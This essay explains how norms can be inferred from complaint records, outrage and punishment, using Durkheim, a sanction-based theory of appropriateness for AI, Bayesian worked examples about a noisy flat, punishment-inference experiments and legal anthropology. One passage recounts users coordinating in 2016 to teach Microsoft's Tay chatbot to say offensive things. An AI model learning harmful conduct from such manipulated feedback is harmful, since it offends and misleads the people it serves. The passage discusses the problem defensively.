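# Learning moral norms from records of complaint and outrage

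## What is a record of complaint, and why learn norms from it?

A complaint record is a stored collection of complaints, reports, verdicts or angry posts in which people object to what others have done. Examples include a city's log of noise calls, a landlord's file of complaint letters, a forum moderator's history of bans and strangers' angry replies to a post. Social scientists can use such records to work out a group's rules. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have become interested in them more recently, because a system that talks and acts among people has to know what conduct those people will accept, and nobody has written most of that down. Both groups use the objections to infer the rules that the objectors had in mind. The reliability of these inferences depends on how objections got into the record and which ones were left out.

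### Norms and sanctions in a block of flats

A norm here means a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, and they disapprove of anyone who breaks it. For example, neighbours in a block of flats expect quiet at one in the morning and think badly of a tenant who plays loud music then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts the rules against theft and promise-breaking as norms, along with rules about how close to stand to someone and how loudly to talk. Norms don't have to be written down, and they can differ from written rules. A lease may require quiet from ten o'clock while the tenants put up with a party until midnight on Saturdays, and a neighbour who complained at half past ten would annoy people.

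The word "norm" often covers two things, which *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separated in work on littering. The descriptive norm is what most people in a group do. The injunctive norm is what most of them think one ought to do, and complaints are evidence about it. If most tenants play loud music at weekends but most also think they shouldn't, the descriptive norm is noise and the injunctive norm is quiet.

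They are somewhat indirect evidence even there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes a person's own belief about what people ought to do from their belief about what *others* think people ought to do, and reports that often only the second kind affects behaviour. The two can differ widely. In a 1972 study, every landlord in the sample was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A letter of complaint shows what its writer minds, but not whether the neighbours mind it too or believe that others do.

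A sanction is any response that shows approval or disapproval of an act, from a frown to a fine. An upstairs neighbour bothered by noise may thump on the floor, look away in the lift the next morning, push a note under the door or write to the managing agent. These are all sanctions, but only the note and the letter are complaints, because a complaint is a stated objection to someone's conduct, made to the offender, to other people or to an authority. Outrage is anger at a perceived moral violation, usually joined to a wish for blame or punishment. Outrage and complaint can each occur without the other. One neighbour may lie awake in a rage and never mention it, while another calmly writes a letter because the lease allows it.

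### Why disapproval is attractive evidence

Someone who watched a block of flats for a year would see that nearly everybody takes the lift and nearly everybody is quiet after midnight, but these regularities alone would not show that the first is a habit and the second an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tooth brushing, a collective morning habit that people keep up whatever they expect of others. A purely behavioural account could not distinguish it from a shared rule of fairness. The difference shows when someone departs from the pattern. Nobody reacts if a tenant takes the stairs, but a neighbour thumps on the ceiling if a tenant plays music at one in the morning.

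Behaviour can also hide a norm that does exist. The same entry cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik people hunted alone to avoid sharing their prey, and went out of their way to avoid receiving gifts. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, when the hunters were in fact trying to avoid the obligations it imposed. Complaints would probably not have revealed much either, since nobody has occasion to object when a man hunts alone.

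Asking people to state their rules is the obvious alternative, but it fails for many norms. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "implicit norm" for a rule that members of a community apply consistently but cannot put into words that all of them would accept. Its examples include the right distance from a conversation partner and the right tip in a restaurant. It also cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on "moral dumbfounding", in which participants condemned private acts such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. When they tried to explain why, they offered one reason after another, dropped each when it conflicted with the story, and finally gave up without changing their verdict. Similarly, the tenants would give different answers if asked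 how loud is too loud, but they may well agree about whether the noise last Saturday was acceptable.

Another advantage of disapproval is that people are good at recognising it. According to Leibo and colleagues, subgroups of a society who disagree about what deserves condemnation still mostly agree on whether a remark is a condemnation. People from different cultures agree less. When the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, she misunderstood repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to apply stronger and stronger sanctions before she understood.

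### Durkheim's external mark

The idea of finding moral rules from how people react to violations is more than a century old. In *The Rules of Sociological Method*, first published in 1895, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim (1982) wanted sociologists to set aside their own notions of what they studied and define it by external characteristics that any observer could check. By this method, a crime is any act that a society punishes. A precept is moral if it carries "the external mark of morality", by which he meant a widespread repressive sanction in which public opinion condemns anyone who violates the precept.

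Durkheim insisted that sociologists count every act a society punishes as a crime. He criticised the Italian criminologist Raffaele Garofalo for counting only acts that offend the permanent part of the moral sense, because Garofalo could select those acts only by using his own morality. By Durkheim's definition, if a society regularly and severely punishes lapses of etiquette, those lapses are crimes in that society, even if this sounds odd to an outsider.

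Durkheim argued that punishment reveals crime rather than causing it, and so gives the inquiry its starting point. He was answering an objection he expected, that his approach treats punishment as what makes an act a crime. The philosopher Bruno Karsenti notes that Durkheim called the sanction a "reagent", like a chemical that makes an invisible substance visible, and that his approach focused on the effects of violation. A rule nobody breaks produces no reaction, so it is hard to find by this method.

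Durkheim argued that an external sign is a safe guide when it occurs "identically and without exception" in all the phenomena of a kind. He also preferred to study social life in its settled forms, such as legal codes and proverbs, because single events fluctuate too much to give the observer a fixed point. A complaint log records single events, and many breaches of a norm never lead to an entry. Anyone who treats the entries as external signs of norms therefore needs some substitute for Durkheim's two precautions.

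### Appropriateness as a pattern of sanctions

Leibo and his co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, go further than Durkheim, for whom the sanction is a sign of the norm. In their theory, patterns of sanctioning *determine* what is appropriate in a group, so an act would stop being inappropriate if people stopped treating it as such. They define a behaviour as normative when a "generically scoped conventional pattern of sanctioning" encourages it or discourages its opposite. "Conventional" means that people reproduce the pattern because of the weight of precedent, disapproving of something because they have seen others disapprove of it. "Generically scoped" means that the pattern holds among strangers across a society. A family's private rule about washing hands at the front door has a narrow scope, so they do not call it a norm.

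The theory rests on a model of how people decide. A person acts, roughly, by answering the question "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?", and fills in the answer from memory and habit much as a language model continues a text. Sanctions work by changing the memories. Let *o* be the present situation, *m* the person's memory, *z* what the two together bring to mind, and *p* the probability of an act *a*. Let *m′* be the same memory with one change: in it, when somebody did *a*, somebody else responded with the signal *s*. The person is sensitive to *s* as a sanction if

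p(a | z(o, m′)) < p(a | z(o, m)).

The person in the formula need not be the one who did *a*. A new tenant who hears two neighbours in the lift complaining about loud music on the third floor learns to keep the volume down, even though nobody has reproached the tenant and the offender may never hear of the conversation. An outsider, human or machine, could learn the same way if given access to such complaints.

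*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), a shorter restatement of their account, contrasts it with rational-choice theories. Those theories also connect norms with patterns of sanctioning, but treat a sanction as a penalty that changes people's incentives. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri locates norms in people's expectations: they prefer to conform on condition that they believe others will conform and approve of conforming. On her view sanctions are one of several kinds of evidence about a norm, whereas Leibo and his colleagues hold that there is nothing further to discover behind the pattern of sanctions. Even on their view, a complaint record contains only a small part of that pattern, which includes everything people in the group do to show disapproval, most of it unwritten. On either account, a hundred letters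 from one tenant do not make a generic pattern.

Learning norms from complaints appeals to builders of AI systems for a practical reason, which is that norms differ between settings and change, sometimes fast. What suits a comedy-writing assistant does not suit a customer-service agent. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a committed minority of around 25% was enough to bring a whole group over to a new convention. They think explicit instructions work better for broad prohibitions than for details that depend on context. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that agents must learn norms from a community's sanctions, because norms are too numerous, changeable and incompletely stated for fixed training data to keep up. They add that sanctions often don't specify which rule the offender broke.

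Leibo and colleagues propose that AI systems learn from the signals people already give one another. A "sanction now" button would be the simplest tool, but they find it too crude. Some communities use dislike buttons, while others ignore the buttons and object in words, so a system would have to detect how its own community expresses disapproval. Leibo and colleagues especially want moderators' records of past enforcement, which would let a system learn from the sanctions humans impose on each other as well as from its own mistakes.

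They see two difficulties with this. Everyone in a community benefits from a well-taught system, but teaching it takes time, so most members will leave the work to others. The feedback may also be dishonest. In 2016 a group of users coordinated to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to say offensive things, and Tay could not judge which teachers were credible. The authors recommend checking whether a user is trustworthy before a system learns from that user, and delaying new norms so they can be tested before they take effect.

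### Four kinds of record

The records a researcher or developer might use fall into four kinds, which differ in who objects and what prompts them.

| Record | Who objects, and to whom | What prompts the entry | In the case of the noisy flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to authorities | Usually someone affected, to a body with power to act | A wish for the authority to step in | A tenant writes to the managing agent |
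| Spontaneous outrage online | Anyone, to whoever is reading | Anger at an event or at a report of one | A tenant posts a video of the party and strangers join in |
| Solicited verdicts | Strangers, to the person who asked | A request for judgment | The music-lover describes the night online and asks who was in the wrong |
| Ratings of an AI system | Users or paid raters, to the developer | An answer on the screen | A user asks a chatbot for a note to the neighbour and marks down a rude draft |

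Complaining to an authority takes some effort, and people who expect nothing to come of it may not bother. Expressing outrage online takes very little effort, and the angry person need not have witnessed the conduct or live in the same country. The best-known solicited verdicts come from AITA, the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where users describe their own conduct and strangers judge it. Users choose which incidents to post and tell only their own side, but the strangers can also decide that they did nothing wrong, so the record contains approval as well as blame. Ratings of an AI system are the hardest of the four to interpret as moral evidence, because a low rating may mean that the answer was rude, or only that it was wrong or dull.

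### From act to record

Several steps separate the music from an entry in any of these records. A breach occurs, someone notices it, disapproves of it and voices the disapproval, and then somebody stores the complaint and perhaps spreads it. Each step can distort what comes after it.

An act enters a record of complaint only if someone notices it and minds. A loud night goes unrecorded if the flat below is empty. Whether people mind also depends on who they are, and outsiders may object to what insiders accept. For example, Leibo and colleagues cite findings that toxicity-scoring systems often rate drag queens' posts as highly toxic because of words that the community uses playfully.

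Many people who disapprove of a breach of social norms say nothing. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) collected people's judgments of how onlookers respond to breaches by those close to them and by strangers. Anger, disgust and contempt were more common towards strangers (65%) than towards people with strong ties to the onlooker (47%), but people were also much more likely to expect the onlooker to do nothing as social distance grew. The study's explanation is that strangers lack the standing to intervene. If this pattern holds outside the study, records of spoken objections will be sparsest for encounters between strangers, where disapproval is most hostile.

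People may express disapproval in ways that no archive of complaints would record. *SCENE* (2026) lists sanctions used in group chats, including a skull or eye-roll emoji from two or more members, an ironic question, and silence while the conversation moves on. A search for complaints in the residents' chat would miss most of these. Similarly, the managing agent keeps letters on file but has no record of thumps on the ceiling.

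The *reporting rate* is the share of disapproving witnesses to a breach whose disapproval enters the record. *Selection* is the wider process that determines which events and which people enter a record, and so makes the record unrepresentative. In an invented example, one block has 12 loud nights in a year. Somebody hears and minds every one, and half of them lead to a letter, which gives 6 letters. Another block has 120 loud nights. Thirty of them wake somebody, 20 of those annoy the person they wake, and 6 lead to a letter. The agent has 6 letters from each block, although the second had ten times as many loud nights.

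An entry can also appear without the earlier links, as when a tenant with a grudge over parking reports music that nobody played. The other links mostly remove cases, but the last one, spreading, can turn a single loud night into thousands of objections. Leibo and colleagues point out that sharing an outraged post takes one press of a button and also lets people show which group they belong to, so a pile-on can give its supporters an illusion of unanimity.

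## What does one act of disapproval tell an observer?

Suppose the managing agent of the block of flats receives one letter, objecting to music at half past ten on a Saturday night. The agent does not know whether the tenants expect quiet at that hour. The letter is some evidence that they do, but its writer may simply dislike the tenant upstairs. The agent has to work out from this one letter both how wrong the act was and why this person objected. Each answer affects the other. A letter from a fair-minded neighbour is good evidence of a norm, while a letter about something plainly harmless suggests that the neighbour is not fair-minded.

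### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the writer's motive matters. The figures here are invented. Before the letter arrives, the agent puts the probability that the music breaks a norm at 0.3. An impartial neighbour who hears it complains with probability 0.4 if there is a norm and 0.05 if there is not. After a letter from that neighbour, the probability of a norm is

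(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 0.77.

A rival of the music-lover complains with probability 0.4 if there is a norm and 0.3 if there is not. The same calculation gives 0.12 / 0.33, or about 0.36, which is only slightly higher than the agent's initial belief. The rival is as likely as the impartial neighbour to report a real breach, but the rival's letter is weak evidence because the rival so often complains when nobody has broken a norm.

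Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so a complaint from someone who rarely complains can be the strongest evidence. The table adds one of the music-lover's friends, who is reluctant to write at all.

| Writer of the letter | Chance of complaining if there is a norm | Chance if there is none | Ratio | Probability of a norm after the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial neighbour | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.77 |
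| Rival | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Friend | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.90 |

Usually the agent does not know whether the writer is impartial or a rival. If the two are equally likely, the letter raises the probability of a norm from 0.3 to 0.49 and the probability that the writer is a rival from 0.5 to 0.68. Agents who reason correctly from the same letter can still learn different things from it, depending on their priors. An agent who began almost sure that the music was acceptable, with a prior of 0.05 for the norm, would end at only 0.11 for the norm but 0.82 for the rival, and so would learn mainly that the writer is probably a rival. An agent who began at 0.95 would barely change either belief.

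### A model with four unknowns

*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) models how people make this double inference and tests the model in online experiments. It studies punishment by an authority, not complaints. Its approach, inverse planning, assumes that observers have a rough idea of how an authority chooses a response and reason backwards from the choice to its causes.

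In the model, the authority compares possible responses, including doing nothing, by three consequences. One is what the response costs or earns the authority. Another is the harm to the person punished, whom the paper calls the target. The last is how well the response fits the wrongness of the act. The value of a response *p* is, leaving out two scaling constants,

U(p) = b · U_target(p) + j · U_justice(p) + s · U_self(p).

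The weights are the authority's motives. The bias *b* is negative if the authority wants to hurt the target and positive if it wants to protect the target, *j* is the justice motive and *s* is selfishness. The probability of choosing *p* is proportional to exp(βU(p)), so the authority usually picks the response with the highest value but sometimes picks another, less often as β grows. The observer sees *p* and revises beliefs about the three motives and the wrongness *w* together:

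P(w, b, j, s | p) ∝ P(p | w, b, j, s) × P(w, b, j, s).

An act's wrongness affects the authority's choice only through the justice term, which is highest when the penalty is proportionate and falls when the penalty is too lenient or too harsh. If *j* is zero, the authority chooses the same penalties for serious and trivial acts, and an observer who knows this learns nothing about *w*. A complaint from someone who objects to everything is uninformative for the same reason.

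### What observers learned in the experiments

Radkani and her co-authors invented societies with unfamiliar acts and penalties so that they could control what participants believed beforehand. In one story, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants, all English-speaking adults in the United States, rated the wrongness of the act and the authority's motives before the authority responded, and again after each of the three possible responses. The effects below are in points on the seven-point scales they used.

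The first study (N = 358) varied what participants knew about either the act or the authority's concern for justice. Across all conditions, they rated an act 0.65 points more wrong after punishment than after no punishment. When the story described the authority as caring about justice and gave no information about the act, the difference was 1.28 points, and participants rated the act 0.61 points more wrong after harsh punishment than after mild punishment. When the authority did not particularly care about justice, the difference between punishment and no punishment shrank by 0.59, to about half its size. The paper describes this as a failure to communicate wrongness, but the remaining difference suggests that distrust only weakened the effect. Punishment had the least effect, roughly 0.3 points, on participants who already knew that the act was harmless and common.

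The same participants did learn about the authority. If they already believed the act was wrong, they judged an authority who punished it to be 2.2 points more motivated by justice than one who did nothing. If they believed it was not wrong, punishment made the authority look about 1.5 points less just, and also biased against the target. An authority who ignored an act they believed was wrong seemed to be protecting the offender.

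The second study (N = 535) told participants whether the authority was an ally or a competitor of the person punished. Participants learned more about wrongness from responses that went against the relationship (punishment by an ally or inaction by a competitor). The effect was modest, with an interaction of 0.27 when participants knew nothing about the authority's sense of justice and 0.18 when they already thought the authority just. The second result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The direction of the effect matches the friend's letter in the table above, which is strong evidence because a friend would rather not write it.

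The third study (N = 361) varied whether punishing harmed the authority, benefited it or had no consequences for it. Participants saw an authority that acted against its own interest as slightly more just and less selfish, with selfishness ratings falling by 0.58 points for each step from benefit to no consequence to harm. The authority's gain or loss made no difference to judgments of wrongness (an interaction of −0.007). This is weak evidence about whether self-interest makes punishment a less informative signal, because participants already knew from the stories whether the act was wrong and had little left to learn.

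With its parameters fixed from the first study, the model made predictions for the second and third that correlated at 0.87 with participants' changes in belief about wrongness, compared with about 0.70 for simpler regressions that used only the harm to the target and the gain to the authority. It also predicted inferences about motives better than the regressions did. Participants' inferences therefore seem to depend on their prior beliefs about both the act and the authority, and no fixed rule such as "harsh punishment means a serious wrong" would reproduce them. Still, these are people's reported beliefs about characters in short stories, and Radkani and colleagues note that such beliefs may not match what people do.

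### When more punishment does not produce agreement

The fourth study tested whether observers who disagree after one punishment come to agree after several. Three groups of 52 to 57 people read that an authority harshly punished four people for daxing on four consecutive days. At the outset, one group believed daxing was wrong, the second was unsure about daxing but thought the authority was just, and the third believed daxing was harmless.

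Radkani and her colleagues then compared the groups in pairs, treating each pair as a small society. The first two groups converged. After four punishments, their average ratings differed by 0.05 points on wrongness and 0.3 on the authority's justice, and both groups thought that daxing was wrong and the authority just. The first and third groups remained 2.0 points apart on wrongness. The punishments also led them to disagree about whether the authority was just. Neither had started with a firm view on that question, but they ended 1.7 points apart.

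That could happen without anyone in this experiment reasoning badly or ignoring the evidence. The sceptical agent in the worked example makes the same inference, and further letters from the same neighbour would mostly confirm its view that the neighbour is a nuisance. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025) reports a related result from five experiments, in which people who agreed with a punished act thought the punisher less legitimate.

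People also bring such differences with them. In the first study, participants who scored higher on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures deference to authority and a wish to punish rule-breakers, rated the invented authorities as more just and the invented acts as more wrong before any punishment. When the researchers simulated further punishments of a mildly wrong act, the gap between high and low scorers persisted or grew. A longer record of sanctions will therefore not by itself settle what a divided group's norms are. However, participants did not come to think an act better because an authority had punished it. Radkani and colleagues think this would happen only if observers suspected the authority of specifically wanting to suppress good conduct.

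### Punishment as a message

The model treats a penalty as something people interpret, and other experiments support that view. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this view with the idea that punishment works as a simple incentive. In its four experiments, people expected harmless punishments that carried a message to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations preferred the harmless ones. They readily looked for the message in a punishment, and expected learning to depend on how easy the message was to infer. These results are encouraging for learning from complaints, since most complaints do the offender no material harm. But the experiments concerned what people expect punishment to teach, which may differ from what it does teach.

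A penalty can even weaken the sense of obligation it seems to signal. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that introduced a fine of 10 shekels, under three dollars, for parents who collected their children late. Lateness nearly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. They argued that parents saw the fine as a price for being late. An observer who knew only about the fine would have inferred that parents had an obligation to be on time, while the parents themselves were ceasing to feel one.

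Bregant, Caruso and Shaw, in *Crime Because Punishment?*, asked 270 adults to imagine a planet whose inhabitants "blick" and "gomp". One group learned only that the aliens punish one act and not the other, and 90% of them thought the punished act morally worse, while 92% thought it more harmful. A second group learned only that one act makes an alien disliked and the other does not, which is closer to the informal disapproval in most complaint records. Their answers were similar, with 83% judging the disliked act worse and 88% judging it more harmful.

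Participants drew different conclusions from punishment and dislike when the two conflicted. A third group compared an act that the aliens punish but do not dislike with one that they dislike but do not punish. The group split almost evenly on which was morally worse, but 65% thought the punished act was more harmful, and only 19% chose the disliked one. In a second study with 125 people, 63% of those who faced this conflict thought the disliked act was more disgusting. So an observer may take punishment as a sign that an act hurt someone, and dislike as a sign that people found an act disgusting, even if both acts seem equally wrong.

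These inferences were much weaker when the acts were real. Bregant and colleagues told 404 people about four minor offences and said that most places punish two of them, chosen at random, but not the other two. Participants rated the punished acts as more wrong, at 40 versus 33 on a 100-point scale. That gap is less than a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with about two standard deviations for the alien acts. Learning whether an act was punished changed how participants judged carrying a switchblade and bringing firewood into a state park from another part of the country. It made no significant difference to how they judged taking home things an employer was throwing away, perhaps because they already had opinions about that. A newcomer to a group, or a machine with no prior information about its norms, would be more like the participants who read about aliens, so a single sanction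 could mislead either of them more than it would someone who already had opinions about the act.

### When the enforcer profits

Radkani and colleagues' third study could not show how an enforcer's self-interest affects an observer who is unsure about the act. The economist Erte Xiao had tested this directly in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience* (2013). Observers in that experiment had to judge whether the person punished had lied or told the truth. Xiao found that when people knew the enforcer could make money by punishing, they no longer took punishment as a sign that someone had violated a norm, and punishment had much less influence on behaviour.

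Their suspicion was reasonable. Xiao and Tan (2014), in *Justification and Legitimate Punishment*, studied a similar game in which a third party sees whether a sender has lied and can then punish the sender. When third parties could profit from punishing, most punished the sender whether or not the sender had lied. In the worked example, the ratio for such an enforcer would be close to 1, so the punishment barely changes the probability that there was a breach.

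Self-interest can also shift beliefs in the other direction. In *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022) ran an experiment with 883 people in which one player chose between two projects. One paid all three players £8, while the other paid the chooser and one partner £12 each and the excluded player £6. Before the choice, another player could impose a £2 fee on each of the two who would gain from the unequal project. In one version, this punisher was the excluded player, who stood to benefit if the fee deterred the unequal choice. In the other, the punisher was the partner, who could only lose money by protecting a stranger.

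The researchers asked participants how appropriate they thought most others would find each project, on a five-point scale. When the punisher was self-interested, participants expected others to rate the equal project 1.8 points above the unequal one without a fee, and 0.6 points above it with a fee. When the punisher had nothing to gain, the fee increased the difference slightly, from 1.1 to 1.4 points. With the self-interested punisher, 13% of choosers switched from the equal project to the unequal one when they faced a fee, compared with 4% with the other punisher.

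The simple Bayes example cannot produce this result, because a rival's letter in that example is weak evidence for a norm and never evidence against one. Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that people may see the unequal choice as fair retaliation against a punisher who is trying to coerce them. If so, the sanction changes the situation that observers are using it to judge. The size of the effect also may not carry over to complaints, because the fee was threatened in advance, whereas a complaint normally follows the act.

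Evidence from people with no stake in the dispute can restore some of a sanction's force. In *Deviant or Wrong?* (Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao, 2018), one player sent money, which was tripled, to another and asked for at least half of the total back, with a small fine for refusal. The fine significantly increased repayment only when repayment was cheap and participants also learned that most people in an earlier survey thought the money *should* go back (the injunctive norm). The managing agent may learn more about the norm from asking a few uninvolved tenants about Saturday nights than from a second letter by the same complainant.

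### From authorities to neighbours

Participants in the invented societies saw penalties of different sizes, and when they trusted the authority, they learned from a harsher penalty that the act was worse. A neighbour who writes a letter of complaint cannot take anyone's jats and can vary only the wording. *Reluctance to Downplay*, a series of studies of how people condemn wrongs of differing severity, argues that people resist toning down their condemnation of the lesser of two wrongs because doing so can look like making light of it. If tenants write this way, the agent will learn less about the difference between a slammed door and a threat from two furious letters than it would from two fines.

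Research on punishment between equals partly fills this gap. Seubert and Böckler (2025), in *Evaluation of third-party punishment depends on its type and severity*, wrote 24 everyday scenes in which a bystander with no official role responds to a wrong. In two small experiments, with 48 and 50 participants, people preferred mild responses and psychological ones, such as giving the offender the cold shoulder. They also preferred responses of the same type as the offence. However, participants judged the punisher and the punishment, so the experiments did not measure how much a peer's rebuke teaches an observer about a norm.

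A penalty that convinces a trusting bystander that an act was serious may convince the offender that the punisher is hostile. In *Severity over source*, Twardawski, Mischkowski and Hechler (2026) let participants steal points worth real money from one another and then face punishment by either the victim or an uninvolved observer. They had expected thieves to see better motives in the observer's punishment, but the thieves made no systematic distinction between the two, except that they suspected observers of caring more about their reputation. The harsher the punishment, the more the thieves attributed it to self-interest and a wish to hurt them.

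Participants in Radkani and colleagues' experiments knew when an authority had caught someone and done nothing, and they learned from that. An agent reading a complaint file has no list of the neighbours who heard the music and let it pass. The participants also watched a single authority, whereas the agent may receive letters from many people. If two impartial neighbours write independently, the second letter raises the probability of a norm in the worked example from 0.77 to 0.96, but the probability stays at 0.77 if the second neighbour merely copied the first.

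## What can be learned about compliance when only breaches are recorded?

Suppose the tenants of a large estate hold two norms equally strongly, one against smoking in the lift and one against playing loud music after midnight. Over a few years, they have 10,000 opportunities to break each norm, and they smoke 10 times and play loud music 1,000 times. Half of all breaches lead to a complaint, so the managing agent's file contains 5 complaints about smoke and 500 about noise. The counts differ only because tenants break the noise norm a hundred times as often, so an agent who used them to measure how much tenants care would wrongly conclude that they mind noise a hundred times as much as smoke.

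The expected number of complaints about an act is a product of three quantities:

complaints = occasions × share of occasions with a breach × share of breaches that lead to a complaint.

People who hold a norm strongly are more likely to complain about each breach, but they also break it less often. Few recorded complaints may therefore mean that hardly anyone cares about the norm, or that people care about it so much that almost nobody breaks it.

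If nobody ever breaks a norm, the product is zero, however angry a breach would make people. The table adds two acts to the invented example.

| Act | Occasions | Times someone did it | Share that led to a complaint | Complaints on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking in the lift | 10,000 | 10 | Half | 5 |
| Loud music after midnight | 10,000 | 1,000 | Half | 500 |
| Lighting a bonfire on the stairs | 10,000 | 0 | No cases | 0 |
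| Taking the stairs instead of the lift | 10,000 | 2,000 | None | 0 |

The file has no entry about fires on the stairs, which would horrify every tenant, or about who takes the stairs, which nobody minds. If the agent knew the number of occasions and the share of breaches that lead to a complaint, it could recover the 10 and the 1,000 by division. Complaint files rarely include either figure, and the share varies with the type of wrong and who suffers it.

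### Trouble cases and trouble-less cases

Legal anthropologists argued over a version of this problem when studying societies without written law. In *The Cheyenne Way* (1941), the lawyer Karl Llewellyn and the anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel worked out Cheyenne law from "trouble cases", disputes and breaches that called for a response. They called these cases "the safest main road into the discovery of law". In one case, people had caused difficulty by borrowing horses without asking, and the Soldier Chiefs announced that nobody should do so from then on.

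They had good reason to distrust rules that people merely state. Holleman (1973), in *Trouble-Cases and Trouble-Less Cases in the Study of Customary Law*, describes learning this in Zululand in 1938. A group of men solemnly confirmed that, under Zulu law, a husband owned the goat his wife had bought with her pottery earnings and could sell it without asking her. When Holleman asked for an example, they answered that no man would do it, because he would be like a rogue stealing from his wife. Holleman later came across a real dispute, in which a man had sold some of his wife's chickens and bought himself a shirt. The headman scolded the couple for how they had treated each other, but did not say whether the husband had the right to sell.

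Disputes cover some norms far better than others. Among Shona communities in what was then Rhodesia, Holleman found many quarrels about bridewealth, the payments a husband's family owes on marriage. The same communities forbade marriage between blood relatives, however distant, but Holleman heard of too few breaches to support a general principle. Disputes over land use were also rare in the remoter areas because land was plentiful there, and informants struggled to remember any. Even so, the informants were rarely confused about who should give way to whom.

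One of the few land disputes nearly misled Holleman. A newcomer had begun to clear a field that another man had farmed eight to ten years earlier, and the former occupier objected. Several panels of informants had told Holleman that a former occupier's claim would always prevail, and in several undisputed cases newcomers had given way as a matter of course. But the headman found for the newcomer, and some of the same informants said afterwards that the decision was right. Months later, Holleman's assistant heard the explanation at a beer party. The former occupier was a troublemaker, and his old neighbours did not want him back. The case would have stood out as unusual among twenty similar ones, but it was the only one of its kind to come before a recognised court there.

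Holleman concluded that where disputes are rare, "trouble-less cases", which are specific instances of people keeping the rules, have to serve as a check on trouble cases. The most useful are transactions such as marriages and transfers of land, which often take place in front of family heads or a local authority who could challenge them. Dutch scholars of Indonesian customary law had treated the presence of such people as a form of "preventive law care". If a headman watches a tenant farmer mark out a field and does not object, that is evidence that the farmer is acting properly. A habit such as tooth brushing does not provide this kind of evidence, because nobody with the authority to object is present.

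An investigator who counts only decided disputes may exclude well-kept norms by definition. The anthropologist Leopold Pospisil compared about 120 stated rules of the Kapauku Papuans with the outcomes of disputes, and counted as law only the decisions and the principles he could abstract from them. He called stated rules that no decision confirmed "dead rules" and excluded them. This test makes it hard to distinguish a rule that is never litigated because everyone obeys it from one that everyone has forgotten.

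In *Limitations of the Case-Method in the Study of Tribal Law*, Gluckman (1973) objected to later enthusiasts for the case method who wanted to make disputes the only focus of the study of law, and pointed out that Hoebel never went so far. Hoebel thought that people's behaviour usually matched their ideal norms, and admitted that few ethnologists could stay long enough to collect enough cases for a complete account. Gluckman suspected that researchers preferred breaches because quarrels are more enticing than observance and easier to study.

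Trouble-less cases are hard to identify, though. Holleman could recognise them only after living in a community long enough to know its ordinary life. Asking about imaginary disputes was a partial substitute, but it failed when the question went beyond people's experience. Informants in the Sabi valley, who had never seen artificial irrigation, could only guess who would have rights to the water in an imaginary furrow. Someone who has only a complaint file can neither observe the community's ordinary life nor question its members.

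### What people notice and pass on

People also hear about breaches more often than good acts in ordinary conversation. For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues texted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada at five random times a day for three days. Each time, participants reported any moral or immoral act they had committed, experienced, witnessed or heard about in the previous hour. According to *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014), a report on the study, 29% of the 13,240 responses included such an act, and moral and immoral acts were about equally common. But participants were about 2.5 times as likely to report hearing about a bad act as a good one. Someone who relied only on hearsay would therefore estimate that about 70% of morally significant acts were bad.

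The even split is not the true ratio of good acts to bad ones either. Participants reported their own moral acts about three times as often as their own immoral acts, which may have offset the unflattering hearsay. Even a survey that asks for good acts as well as bad ones misses most compliance, because participants decide for themselves what counts as a moral event. Giving a sandwich to a homeless person counted, but few people would think to report paying for their shopping or keeping their music down. Honest dealing may also be too ordinary for people to mention. Science News noted that acts of care far outnumbered acts of harm, but accounts of unfairness and dishonesty outnumbered accounts of fairness and honesty.

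People learn about much wrongdoing secondhand. Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Punishment in Everyday Life*, analysed 1,360 reports of other people's immoral acts from the same project. Participants had been the target of 12% of these acts, witnessed 23%, and learned of the other 65% indirectly, for example through gossip or the media. They wanted to punish the acts they had heard about more than the ones they had witnessed (2.9 against 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6), even after the researchers allowed for how wrong participants thought each act was.

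People may have a sensible reason to pay attention to bad acts. *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard explanation that bad people often behave well but good people rarely behave badly, so a bad act reveals more about someone's character. Gossip about a neighbour who smokes in the lift helps people decide whether to trust that neighbour, but it does not help an outsider estimate how many people keep the rule.

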